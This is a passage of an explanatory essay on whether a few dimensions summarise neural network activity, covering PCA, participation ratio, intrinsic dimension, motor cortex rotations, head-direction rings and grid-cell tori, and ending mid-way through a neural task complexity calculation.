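# Can a few dimensions summarise a large neural network? Evidence from brains and artificial networks

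## What a low-dimensional summary is and how dimensions are counted

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another. In a brain the units are nerve cells, and in an artificial network they are numerical variables in a computer program. Behaviour comes from the joint activity of thousands or billions of units. Nobody can tell what a network is doing by watching thousands of units at once, so researchers replace the activity of all the units with a much shorter list of numbers, called a low-dimensional summary, and study that instead. The remainder is whatever the summary leaves out.

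Neuroscientists began using low-dimensional summaries in earnest in the early 2000s. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, recalls the surprise at finding that a handful of components accounted for most of the activity of dozens to hundreds of recorded neurons, in circuits as different as the locust's olfactory system and the monkey's premotor cortex, which prepares movements. In later recordings of much larger populations in mice, however, nearly every neuron was needed to account fully for the responses to stimuli. Perich thinks the two sets of findings probably do not conflict, because "dimensionality" means several things. That seems right, but clarifying the definitions leaves open the harder question of whether a few dimensions that describe most of a network's activity also describe what the network does.

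### Activity as a point in space

An experimenter who records N neurons at once gets N numbers at each moment, one firing rate per neuron. A firing rate is the number of electrical pulses (spikes) a neuron sends per second. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, treat those numbers as the coordinates of a single point, the neural state, in a space with one axis per neuron. As the activity changes, the point moves. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) includes a plot of this space for three neurons, made from simulated spike counts. The points could lie anywhere in a three-dimensional box, but most lie close to a plane, so two coordinates locate a state almost as well as three.

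The cloud of points is flat because the neurons do not vary independently. The covariance matrix records how they vary together. It is an N-by-N table, and its entry for neurons i and j is the average, over all recorded moments, of the product of their deviations from their own mean rates:

C_ij = average of (x_i − mean of x_i) × (x_j − mean of x_j)

In a covariance matrix, the entry for two different neurons is large and positive when their firing rates rise and fall together, and near zero when the rates have no linear relation. The diagonal contains each neuron's variance.

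Principal component analysis (PCA) converts this table into a new set of axes. The first principal component is the direction along which the activity varies most. The next is the direction of greatest variance among all those perpendicular to it, and so on until there are N of them. In matrix terms the directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N, are its eigenvalues. Keeping all N components loses nothing, since PCA only rotates the axes. The summary comes from keeping the first K and dropping the others, and its explained variance is the share of all fluctuation that the kept components hold:

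(λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N)

### Ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. It depends on the equipment and gives no information about how the activity is organised. The embedding dimension, which PCA estimates, is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on the possibly curved surface that the activity occupies.

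Perich explains the difference with a printed article folded into an origami crane. Two coordinates locate any word on the sheet, before and after folding, so the sheet is intrinsically two-dimensional. The crane, however, takes up three dimensions. PCA would recover the crane's shape, but reading the text requires a nonlinear method that unfolds the paper. Both descriptions are correct, and which one is useful depends on whether one wants to study the crane's shape or read the text.

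The same thing happens with neurons. Perich imagines a recording of 1,000 neurons in which it takes 900 principal components to reconstruct the activity relevant to behaviour. This high embedding dimension matters to anyone building a model or a brain implant, but the activity could still follow a much simpler curved structure within those 900 dimensions. He also gives a real example from rats, in which the activity of more than a hundred grid cells, which track the animal's position, lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. Two coordinates are enough to locate a point on that surface, but it takes about six straight axes to contain the whole surface.

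In one artificial example, the extra axes come from the way a two-dimensional surface bends. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained networks of 256 units on simple laboratory tasks. In one task, the network had to respond at once in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity started at rest and spread out towards a ring of end states, one for each direction, and the paths together formed a cone. The time since the trial began and the angle of the response are enough to locate any state on the cone. But the cone tilts and bends through many directions of the 256-dimensional space, and a standard linear test, which keeps only components larger than those in shuffled data, gave seven dimensions. The group's own estimator, which works on small neighbourhoods where a curved surface is nearly flat, gave 2.35.

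Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, concludes from this that a linear method gives an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. Finding few linear dimensions is therefore evidence of simple structure, but finding many is not evidence against it. This rule holds only if the method counts every axis the activity occupies, and most published counts stop before that point.

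### Where to stop counting

In real recordings, the variance usually declines gradually from one axis to the next instead of dropping to zero after the first K, so researchers have to decide how many axes to count. One convention is to count the axes needed to capture a fixed share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common choice, and other groups use thresholds as high as 99%.

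The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

If D components have the same variance c and the others have none, the participation ratio is (Dc)² / (Dc²) = D, as expected. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out its advantage over counting non-zero variances in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*: an additional tiny component adds one to the count but hardly changes the participation ratio. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on how one brain area's activity predicts another's, describes a typical use case, a channel with nominally ten dimensions, about two of which carry most of the predictive information.

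How much the choice of measure matters is easy to work out. Take 1,000 components whose variances fall as 1/n, so that the tenth has a tenth of the variance of the first. This is a power-law spectrum, and one close to what researchers have measured in mouse visual cortex. The variances sum to 7.485 and their squares to 1.644, so the participation ratio is 7.485² / 1.644, or about 34. Other measures, applied to the same 1,000 numbers, give very different counts:

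| Measure | Dimensions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 34 |
| Effective rank (from the entropy of the variances) | 180 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 224 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 473 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 688 |

Someone who reports 34 dimensions will call this network low-dimensional, and someone who reports 688 will not, though both counts are correct. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the few large ones dominate it and the long tail counts for little. Here the first 34 components explain 55% of the variance, less than the 70–80% that defenders of the participation ratio sometimes say is usual for a number of components equal to the ratio. Effective rank gives the tail more weight. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both measures to gauge the variety of language models'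 outputs, warns that they can differ when the tail is heavy. In this example they differ by a factor of five.

The problem comes more from the spectrum than from the formulas. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) treats the participation ratio as a measure of the scale on which variances decay, which makes sense when there is such a scale, but a power law has none. In the example, components 11 to 100 hold 30% of the variance and components 101 to 1,000 hold another 31%, so there is no natural rank at which to stop. Extending the list to 10,000 components raises the participation ratio to 58 and the number of components needed for 80% of the variance to about 1,400.

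The same is true of real data. When Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the responses of roughly 10,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex to 2,800 photographs, they needed about 1,200 components to explain 95% of the variance, and got a participation ratio of about 140. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension were 189 and 215 in two recordings. The intrinsic dimension can exceed the participation ratio because the participation ratio is a kind of average, not an upper limit. In some of the same group's trained networks, the participation ratio was close to 1 for activity that clearly had two coordinates, because one component had far more variance than the others.

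Recording too little also distorts the count. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for what happens when an experimenter computes the participation ratio from P stimuli and Q neurons drawn from a much larger system whose true value is γ:

1 / PR measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

Suppose γ is 200 and a laboratory records 100 neurons while showing an animal 100 stimuli. The right-hand side is 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/200 = 1/40, so the laboratory reports 40 dimensions instead of 200. A small experiment will therefore measure a low dimension in almost any network. The rule assumes large numbers and evenly sized responses, but the bias it describes is general. The bias comes from terms in the averages that use the same neuron or stimulus twice, and Chun and colleagues largely remove it by leaving those terms out.

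Building a covariance matrix also requires dividing the recording into time steps, and Humphries shows that the length of the step can drastically change the measured dimension. With short steps, neurons must fire at nearly the same moment to count as correlated. This is rare, so they look more independent and the dimension goes up. In a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice behaving spontaneously, 128 components held 86% of the variance shared across the population. The original paper took this as evidence of a high-dimensional signal, but Humphries notes that 128 is about 1% of the possible maximum, which could equally be called low. The imaging ran at about two frames a second, far slower than spikes, so 128 is a lower bound on the dimension at finer time steps. It is also an upper bound on the intrinsic dimension, because the method was linear.

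### Separating reliable variance from noise

All the counts so far treat all fluctuations alike, though some are noise. Neurons fire irregularly, and instruments add errors. The usual remedy is to keep the large components and discard the small ones as noise. Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data* (2023), a university tutorial, argues that large components may be noise and small ones may be signal. Even a table of random numbers has a smoothly declining spectrum, with some variance at every rank. Signal differs from noise in that it recurs when the measurement is repeated.

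Stringer and colleagues built on this when they developed cross-validated PCA for the photograph experiment, published as *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). They showed every image twice and ran ordinary PCA on the first set of responses to find the axes. They then projected both sets onto each axis and computed the covariance between the two projections. If each response is a signal plus noise that is independent between showings, the noise cancels on average and the covariance equals the variance of the signal. An axis of pure noise therefore gives a value around zero, sometimes slightly below it, while one with a little signal gives a small positive value and counts as reliable however low it ranks.

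The Bonner Lab tutorial applies the method to brain scans of a person who saw 700 images twice. On linear axes, the reliable variance seems to level off after about ten components, so a reader might keep only those. On logarithmic axes, the variance keeps falling at a steady slope.

When an animal behaves spontaneously in the dark, its neural activity never repeats exactly, so there are no repeats to compare. Shared variance component analysis instead compares two halves of the population. The analyst splits the neurons into two spatially separate groups and the recording into training and test periods. In the training periods, the analyst finds pairs of directions, one in each group, along which the groups' activity varies together most strongly. In the test periods, the analyst projects each group's activity onto its direction and checks how well the two projections agree. Noise that arises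 in one neuron cannot appear in both groups, so the agreement measures reliable variance. Factor analysis, an older technique, has a similar aim. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* uses it to divide the covariance of spike counts into shared and independent parts.

These methods discard different things. Cross-validated PCA discards whatever differs between two showings of an image, including a real signal about whether the mouse was running. Comparing halves of the population keeps the running signal but discards any signal that only one neuron carries. Humphries worries about this second kind of loss, because a low-dimensional summary would drop "soloists", neurons largely independent of their neighbours, as noise. Modelling work he cites suggests that in visual cortex these neurons have the most consistent responses to a stimulus.

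Dimensionality is also hard to estimate. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* identifies recordings with more neurons than trials, which now include most large recordings, as a serious statistical problem. Chun and colleagues extend their correction to noise by multiplying responses from two separate trials, an approach similar to cross-validated PCA.

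A percentage of explained variance therefore means little unless the reader knows which variance it refers to. In *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep*, which recorded from six mice, the first two components explained 68% of the shared variance. Shared variance was about 66% of the total, so these components explained roughly 44% of the total variance. *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* split the activity of two monkeys reaching for objects into a part common to all the movements, a part that depended on the particular movement, and noise. Explaining 90% of the variance in the common part took two components in both monkeys. The movement-dependent part took 16 components in one monkey and 23 in the other, and the noise took 49 and 73. A two-component summary would therefore have captured most of the common activity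 but shown very little about which object the monkey was reaching for.

### Variance is not relevance

Even perfectly reliable variance may be unrelated to behaviour. In the simplest account, downstream areas, muscles and the output layers of artificial networks receive a weighted sum of the activity, called a readout. Geometrically, a readout is the projection of the neural state onto one direction, and that direction need not align with the directions of large variance.

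A summary can capture almost all the variance in a network's activity and still predict none of its behaviour. Suppose the activity varies independently along two axes, with a variance of 99 on the first and 1 on the second, and the output depends only on the second. PCA picks the first axis as its first component, which explains 99% of the variance but predicts nothing about the output. The participation ratio is 1.02. Repeating the trials would not expose the problem, since both axes may be entirely reliable. The participation ratio also depends on how the activity is scaled. If the experimenter rescales the two axes to equal variance, as many do with neurons before running PCA, the ratio rises to 2, even though the network and its behaviour have not changed.

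This is an extreme case constructed to make the point, and how often real networks resemble it is an empirical question. But the underlying complaint is common among people who use these methods. *Sparse component analysis* (2026), a post explaining recent work by Zimnik and colleagues, notes that the directions that explain variance may not separate one computation from another. A partial solution is to count only the variance that matters to a recipient, as the reduced-rank tutorial does when it applies the participation ratio to the part of one population's activity that predicts another's. This requires knowing or guessing what the recipient is.

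### Three standards of capture

Papers often state that a few dimensions "capture" a network's activity, and the word covers claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, a low-dimensional summary describes a network's activity by reproducing most of it, or most of its reliable part. The measure of success is explained variance, which does not involve behaviour.

A summary is predictive if it alone lets us predict what the animal or program will do as well as the full activity does. We can test this by adding dimensions and checking whether the predictions improve. Humphries reports that in the sea slug *Aplysia*, five to eight dimensions accounted for 80% of the variance in the motor system during an escape gallop, and adding more did not improve the decoding of motor output.

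Replacement is an even stricter standard. The network must behave the same, on both new and familiar inputs, when someone replaces its internal activity with the summary as it runs and discards the rest.

A summary can predict a network's output but fail to produce it when it replaces the full activity. Suppose the two-axis example had a third axis that carried an exact copy of the second, and nothing downstream used the copy. A decoder trained on the copy would predict the output perfectly, but if the network ran with only the copy left in place, the output would stay constant. In a recurrent network, where activity at one moment feeds into the next, the activity that a summary discards can also affect the output later, even if no readout uses it at the time.

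New inputs matter because a summary can succeed through a coincidence in the old ones. Suppose that on every familiar input, the activity on the second axis is exactly a tenth of that on the first. One component then explains all the variance, predicts the output, and can replace the activity without changing behaviour, so no measurement on these inputs would reveal a problem. If a new input then produces one unit of activity on the second axis and none on the first, the summary still applies the old proportion and returns only 1/101 of a unit on the second axis. An output equal to the activity on that axis would be about 0.01 instead of 1.

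Experimenters can test replacement only partly and indirectly in a living brain, but they can do it routinely in an artificial network, where they can read and rewrite every unit. For that reason, Jazayeri and Ostojic recommend a related approach, which is to train a very small network on the activity of a large one and check whether the small one still solves the task.

How good a low-dimensional summary must be depends on its purpose. Humphries separates two positions that are often illustrated with the same plots. His weak principle is that dimension reduction is a convenient tool for viewing data that people could not otherwise take in. This does not imply that the brain itself works with so few dimensions, so the summary needs to describe the data well, while prediction is useful but not required. His strong principle is that the circuit computes with the low-dimensional signal, and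 that the many neurons are a noisy, damage-tolerant way of carrying it. In its most extreme form, this principle makes a single neuron's tuning a by-product, so a cell that fires before a left turn does so because it contributes heavily to the population's pattern for "left".

Description cannot establish the strong principle, because someone who holds the weak one can accept every figure for explained variance and still regard the low-dimensional signal as a side effect of some other code. Prediction helps more, but only replacement directly tests whether the circuit can work without the activity that the summary leaves out. Humphries thinks both principles are at work in the brain. He thinks independent evidence, such as circuits that keep working after they lose neurons, favours the strong one. He also lists facts that the strong principle does not easily explain, such as why the mouse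 cortex should need 117 distinct types of neuron if any generic network could produce the same few dimensions.

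## Recordings from restricted tasks: where a few dimensions were enough

Low-dimensional summaries became well regarded because of experiments in which an animal repeated one task, or a few similar ones, many times. The best-known examples come from the area of monkey motor cortex that controls the arm, and from two groups of cells that track a rodent's heading and position. In each case, a few dimensions revealed patterns in activity that had looked confusing when neurons were examined one at a time. How much of the activity these dimensions captured, and how well they predicted behaviour, varied more than people often assume.

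### Rotations during reaching

During a monkey's reach, a motor cortex neuron's firing rate may rise, fall and rise again. The neuron's firing rates for different reaches during preparation are almost uncorrelated with its rates for those reaches during movement. Older theories held that each neuron's firing rate represents parameters of the movement, such as hand velocity, but researchers disagreed about which ones.

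Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, tested a different idea, which they had proposed earlier. They treated motor cortex as a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines how it changes next. On this view, preparation sets the starting state and the movement unfolds from there. The same rule should then govern how the state changes during every reach, so if the state rotates, it should rotate in the same direction for all reaches, even those that go opposite ways.

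They analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, plus 364 simultaneous recordings from electrode arrays in two of them. Each data set covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The group averaged each neuron's firing rate over repeated trials, kept the first six principal components, and fitted the equation

dx/dt = M x, where M = −Mᵀ

Here x is the six-number state, and the condition on M allows only rotations. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* (2019), a critique of this work, explains that this is because the condition makes the change in the state always perpendicular to the state itself. In two dimensions the equation becomes dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, which describes a point circling at a constant speed. The method, called jPCA, then finds the plane with the strongest rotation.

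In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the neural state rotated in a plane, in the same direction for every kind of reach, including those that curved clockwise and anticlockwise. This plane accounted for 28% of the total variance on average. Most data sets had two or three such planes, rotating at different frequencies, which together accounted for 50–70%.

The picture of rotating activity therefore leaves out almost three-quarters of the variance. It is also weak evidence on its own, because jPCA finds the strongest rotation in any data, even if that rotation is weak. The angle between the state and its direction of change is better evidence. It is 90 degrees for a pure rotation and zero for a state that only moves outwards. The angles clustered near 90 degrees in the neural recordings, but just above zero in simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity and in the monkeys'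 muscle activity.

The evidence on prediction is weaker. Churchland and colleagues reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding together two rotations of fixed frequency, one fast and one slow, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But they fitted the size and phase of these rotations to the muscle activity rather than measuring them from the neurons. Rotations could therefore generate a reach, but this fit does not establish that the recorded rotations do.

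### Simpler explanations of the rotations

Two neurons that respond in the same way, one slightly later than the other, trace a loop when plotted against each other, so rotations can appear without a dynamical system. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, varied the delay between firing and movement across neurons, and obtained rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) offers a related explanation, in which waves of activity travelling through the cortex reach different neurons at different times.

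In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham published a general test for objections of this kind. The analyst generates otherwise random surrogate data that share chosen simple features with the recording, such as how activity covaries across time, conditions or neurons, and then runs the same analysis on the surrogates. If a structure appears there just as strongly, the simple features are enough to explain it.

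To test the rotations in a similar way, Michaels and colleagues shuffled which response belonged to which reach, separately for each neuron, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the recorded activity depended specifically on the true pairing of responses and reaches, unlike those in their velocity-tuned simulation, so varied delays alone do not explain the recorded rotations.

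*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) reached a similar conclusion by testing whether activity is simpler to describe with a few patterns across neurons or with a few patterns across conditions. In idealised linear models, a simpler description across neurons is a sign that the neurons reflect outside variables, while a simpler description across conditions is a sign that the population follows its own dynamics. Every data set from visual cortex was simpler across neurons, and every data set from motor cortex was simpler across conditions. Of the existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

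These tests favour a dynamical system, but they don't show where it is. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) studied monkeys that had to hold an arm steady while a mechanical load pushed it. Rotations appeared in motor cortex and in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position. The dynamical system may therefore include the limb and the senses as well as motor cortex. Rotations are also weak or absent in motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects, so they are not a general summary of what the area does.

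### Dimensions shared across tasks

If the dimensions are a property of the circuit, they should reappear when the task changes. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from the hand area of motor cortex in three monkeys. Each session included 45 to 91 units (single neurons or small clusters of them). In some sessions the monkeys made several kinds of wrist movement, with and without resistance. In others they squeezed a tube, or picked up a ball and dropped it elsewhere.

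Twelve principal components captured an average of 73% of the variance in each task. Individual units behaved very differently from one task to the next, with an average correlation of 0.15 between wrist tasks and 0.11 between grasping tasks. But the twelve-dimensional spaces were close to parallel, and the three smallest angles between the spaces for two tasks averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees. To test whether angles this small could arise by chance, the group used Elsayed and Cunningham's method to generate surrogate data that kept the covariance over time and across targets but not across neurons. The measured angles were well below the resulting significance thresholds of about 31, 39 and 45 degrees.

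The group also projected the activity from one task onto the twelve dimensions of another. These captured 83% as much variance as the task's own dimensions, or roughly 61% of the total instead of 73%. Much of the structure therefore carried over, although a summary fitted to one task described another less well.

The same recordings show that components with more variance can be less relevant to muscle activity. Gallego and colleagues separated the activity in the wrist tasks into components that followed the target, the task, or the time since the trial began. Two target-related components predicted muscle activity a little over half as well as all twelve components. The time-related components held more variance but predicted muscle activity worse, by a factor of about 2.5.

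The full set of twelve explained only about half of the variance in muscle activity, and this analysis did not compare it with a decoder that used every unit. The summary therefore predicts muscle activity to some degree, but we can't tell how much the rest of the recorded activity would add. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes such a comparison in monkey higher visual cortex, where a decoder that read the animal's choice from the first principal component alone did almost as well as one that used the whole data set. For a single choice in a single task, that comes close to meeting the predictive standard.

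Low-dimensional summaries also help researchers compare motor cortex recordings from different days. Solla (2023) estimates in *Low dimensional manifolds for neural dynamics* that a reach involves about a million neurons there. An implanted array records around a hundred, and not the same ones every day. Once a linear transformation aligns the low-dimensional activity from different days, the activity looks stable and continues to predict the monkey's movements. This would be hard to explain if the few dimensions were specific to the neurons the array happened to sample.

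Not all movements share the same dimensions. Gallego and colleagues cite work in mice in which the dimensions used for reaching were perpendicular to those used for walking on a treadmill. They suggest this is because walking depends less on motor cortex, which is plausible, but the finding of shared dimensions then applies only to a family of skilled arm and hand movements.

### The head-direction ring

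A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, and different cells prefer different directions. Theorists explained these cells with a continuous attractor network, in which the connections between neurons confine their joint activity to a continuous set of patterns. The cells can be drawn in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. The connections keep a single bump of activity among neighbouring cells, and when the animal turns, signals about its movement shift the bump around the circle. The position of the bump is a single number that specifies the network's state. The possible states therefore form a ring, and should do so whatever input the network receives.

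Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) note in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* that a few dozen cells are enough to reveal the ring in the rodent thalamus. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) followed the ring from waking into sleep. *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, an essay in The Transmitter defending this kind of analysis, gives the ring as an example of a structure that persists across individuals and in sleep.

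The ring of activity persists during sleep, when the head is not turning, so it must reflect something in the circuit. In an awake animal, the activity might form a ring merely because the cells respond to where the head points, and those directions form a circle. There is no comparable evidence for the rotations in motor cortex, which researchers have seen only while the arm moves or resists a load.

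As a description, the ring needs only one intrinsic dimension, though more than one straight axis. It is also predictive, because position on the ring corresponds to the direction the animal faces. Recordings alone cannot show whether it meets the standard of replacement. In the fruit fly, recordings had identified neurons that track the fly's heading and seem to work as a ring attractor. A map of the connections between these neurons then allowed researchers to build a specific circuit model of how such cells convert directions relative to the body into directions relative to the outside world, as Urai and colleagues describe.

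### The grid-cell torus

Each grid cell in the rodent's medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. When the animal moves one full lattice spacing, the whole module returns to its starting state. This is true along two different directions, so the possible states form a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that Perich used as an example. Attractor models had predicted this shape, but confirming it required recording far more cells than confirming the ring did.

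The six straight axes that a torus of this kind takes up also follow from a simple model. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses the standard idealisation of a grid cell's firing as a sum of three plane waves, whose directions differ by 60 degrees. For a cell i with its lattice shifted by φᵢ, the rate at position x is, up to a constant,

rᵢ(x) = cos(k₁·(x − φᵢ)) + cos(k₂·(x − φᵢ)) + cos(k₃·(x − φᵢ))

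Each cosine splits into a part proportional to cos(k·x) and a part proportional to sin(k·x). The activity of every cell in the module is therefore a weighted sum of the same six functions of position, so the population's activity spans at most six dimensions, however many cells there are. But the three vectors k add up to zero when their directions are chosen suitably, so two of the phases determine the third, and the activity has only two intrinsic dimensions.

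Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and found six modules of grid cells, each with 66 to 189 cells. The rats searched for food in a square box 1.5 metres wide, ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept. For each module, the group kept the first six principal components, which held a particularly large share of the variance. They tested the shape of the activity by placing a ball around each recorded state and gradually enlarging the balls together. As the balls merge, holes appear in the combined shape and then fill in. A torus should produce one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity that last much longer than any other features. While the rats foraged, all six modules showed these four features, which always lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

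The group also used the two loops as coordinates, assigning each of 1,200 representative states an angle around each loop. They then worked out where on the torus each cell fired most. For any other moment, they could find the position on the torus by averaging the cells' preferred positions, weighted by how strongly each cell was firing. This position moved smoothly as the rat moved, but it doesn't fully specify the rat's location because places one lattice spacing apart share the same state.

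The group next tested whether an individual cell's firing was better predicted by position on the torus, which takes two numbers to specify, or by the rat's actual position on the floor, which the cells are supposed to represent. To keep the comparison fair, they left that cell out when they decoded the position on the torus, and took the map of the torus from a different session. In five of the six modules, the position on the torus predicted the cell's activity better.

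The torus usually persisted during sleep, appearing in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The cells kept roughly the same places on it as when the rat was awake. One module with only 72 cells showed no torus in either kind of sleep. Another showed one in slow-wave sleep only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the 69 cells that fired in bursts, so the result depends on which cells are included. Models in which grid cells inherit their pattern from their inputs can also produce a torus, but Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict that it stays the same in conditions that alter the correlations between the hippocampus's position-tracking cells.

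*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) found the torus again in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The mice could move in only one dimension, but their grid cell activity still covered a two-dimensional surface, so the task alone did not set the intrinsic dimension. It is less clear why the torus appears. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, conclude from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role.

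The torus meets the descriptive standard for the part of the activity that concerns position, and it is predictive within that part. Six components are a good choice for finding the torus, because it was clearest with six, but the activity they leave out may be signal of another kind rather than noise. Gardner and colleagues stopped at six partly because the rat's position explained little of the later components, and they suggest that other, unknown variables may explain those components better.

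### Why curved codes defeat linear summaries

The ring and the torus fit into a few straight axes because each cell is broadly tuned, responding over a large part of the ring or torus. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show how quickly a few axes stop being enough as tuning narrows.

Their simplest example is a population that encodes one circular variable, such as an angle, scaled so that a full turn has length 1. Each neuron responds most strongly at its preferred value, and its response falls off as a bell curve of width σ. When σ is small, two well-separated angles activate entirely different neurons, so the two population states are perpendicular and need separate axes. The activity therefore moves along new axes as the angle changes.

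For a large population with evenly spaced preferences, the variances along the principal components are proportional to

exp(−4π²σ²p²), for p = 0, ±1, ±2, …

The narrower the tuning, the more slowly these variances fall. Reaching 95% of the total variance takes about 0.44/σ dimensions, where σ is the tuning width. A width of 0.1, or 36 degrees, gives four or five dimensions. A width of 0.01 gives about 44, even though one number still locates every state. Such narrow tuning is realistic, since a single position-tracking cell in the rodent hippocampus can cover less than 1% of a large environment.

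The number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a width of 0.1 in each direction, the same calculation gives about 24 dimensions for two variables and 130 for three. For eight variables, De and Chaudhuri estimate more than 600,000. More data or less noise would not change this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited, noiseless recordings. A lower threshold would not prevent the exponential growth either, because it occurs for any fixed share of the variance.

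De and Chaudhuri suggest several possible reasons why PCA has worked so well in motor cortex. Simple tasks may limit the dimension of any activity recorded during them. Brain areas may also differ in how they encode information. If motor cortex turns a starting state into a pattern of movement, as the dynamical account holds, its activity may stay close to a flat space because the underlying dynamics do. In that case, we could not infer from PCA's success in motor cortex that it would work as well in areas with narrowly tuned cells.

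### The present defence

Supporters of the approach now define a neural manifold without relying on flat spaces. In *A neural manifold view of the brain* (2025), Perich, Narain and Gallego describe it as the set of collective states open to a population of neurons, given internal constraints, such as the connections between neurons, and external ones, such as the animal's current behaviour. They regard this set as a meaningful biological entity and the mathematical summary as a description of it.

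Behaviour is one of the constraints, however, so the shape of a manifold found in a single task could come mostly from the task. The ring and the torus are the best evidence against this, because they persist in sleep. The evidence for motor cortex is weaker, because it consists mainly of similarities between related movements.

The definition also concerns all possible states, but a recording contains only the states that occurred while the animal was being recorded. If a monkey's neural activity stays within twelve dimensions while it squeezes a tube, the monkey may be unable to produce activity outside them, or the task may not have required it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to give the animal a reason to produce other activity, as some have done with brain-computer interfaces that reward activity outside the usual dimensions.

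## Theory: when low dimensionality is expected and when a summary is exact

Seven dimensions is surprisingly few for the activity of a hundred neurons only if that activity could have had many more. During one short reach, a monkey's neural activity has little time to vary, however the neurons are wired. Theorists have worked out how much of the low dimensionality in recordings follows from such limits. They have also described a type of network whose activity a few numbers capture exactly.

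### A limit set by the task and by smooth activity

*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) derives an upper limit on dimension that does not require knowledge of the wiring. It relies on neural activity changing smoothly. If a population needs about τ milliseconds to reach a noticeably different state, a movement lasting T milliseconds has room for roughly T/τ different states, and the activity cannot spread over many more dimensions than that.

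The covariance matrix compares pairs of neurons. To derive the limit, one compares pairs of moments instead, by multiplying the population's states at the two moments neuron by neuron and averaging the products. The resulting table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a common scale factor, so it gives the same participation ratio. In terms of the table's entries, that ratio is

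PR = (sum of the diagonal entries)² / (sum of the squares of all entries)

Suppose there are n moments and every diagonal entry is 1, which makes the numerator n². The activity is smooth, so each moment resembles its neighbours and the entries near the diagonal are large. If each moment resembles about w others, the denominator is at least about n × w. The participation ratio is then at most about n/w, which is T/τ.

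To prove this, Gao and colleagues simplify the table by setting the similarity between distant moments to zero and replacing all entries for the same time separation with their average. Neither step changes the numerator or raises the denominator, so the dimension of the simplified data is at least as high as that of the real data.

The exact constant depends on how similarity declines with time. In the motor cortex recordings that the group analysed, it fell roughly as a bell curve, exp(−t²/τ²), which gives a limit of √(2/π) × T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ. When a task has several parameters, such as time and direction, their limits multiply. The product is the neural task complexity, or NTC:

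NTC = (2/π)^(K/2) × (L₁/λ₁) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

Here K is the number of task parameters, L_k is the range of the kth parameter, and λ_k is the distance over which activity stays correlated as that parameter changes. If D is the participation ratio and M the number of recorded neurons, the theorem is

D ≤ the smaller of M and NTC

The recordings came from two monkeys, H and G, that reached from a central point to eight targets around it. This task has two parameters, the time since the trial's window began and the direction of the reach. The window lasted 600 milliseconds. In monkey H the activity stayed correlated for 126 milliseconds and across 1.82 radians, or about 104 degrees, so the calculation is

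- time: √(2/π) × 600/126 = 3.80
- direction: √(2/π) × 2π/1.82 = 2.75
- NTC: 3.80 × 2.75 = 10.5

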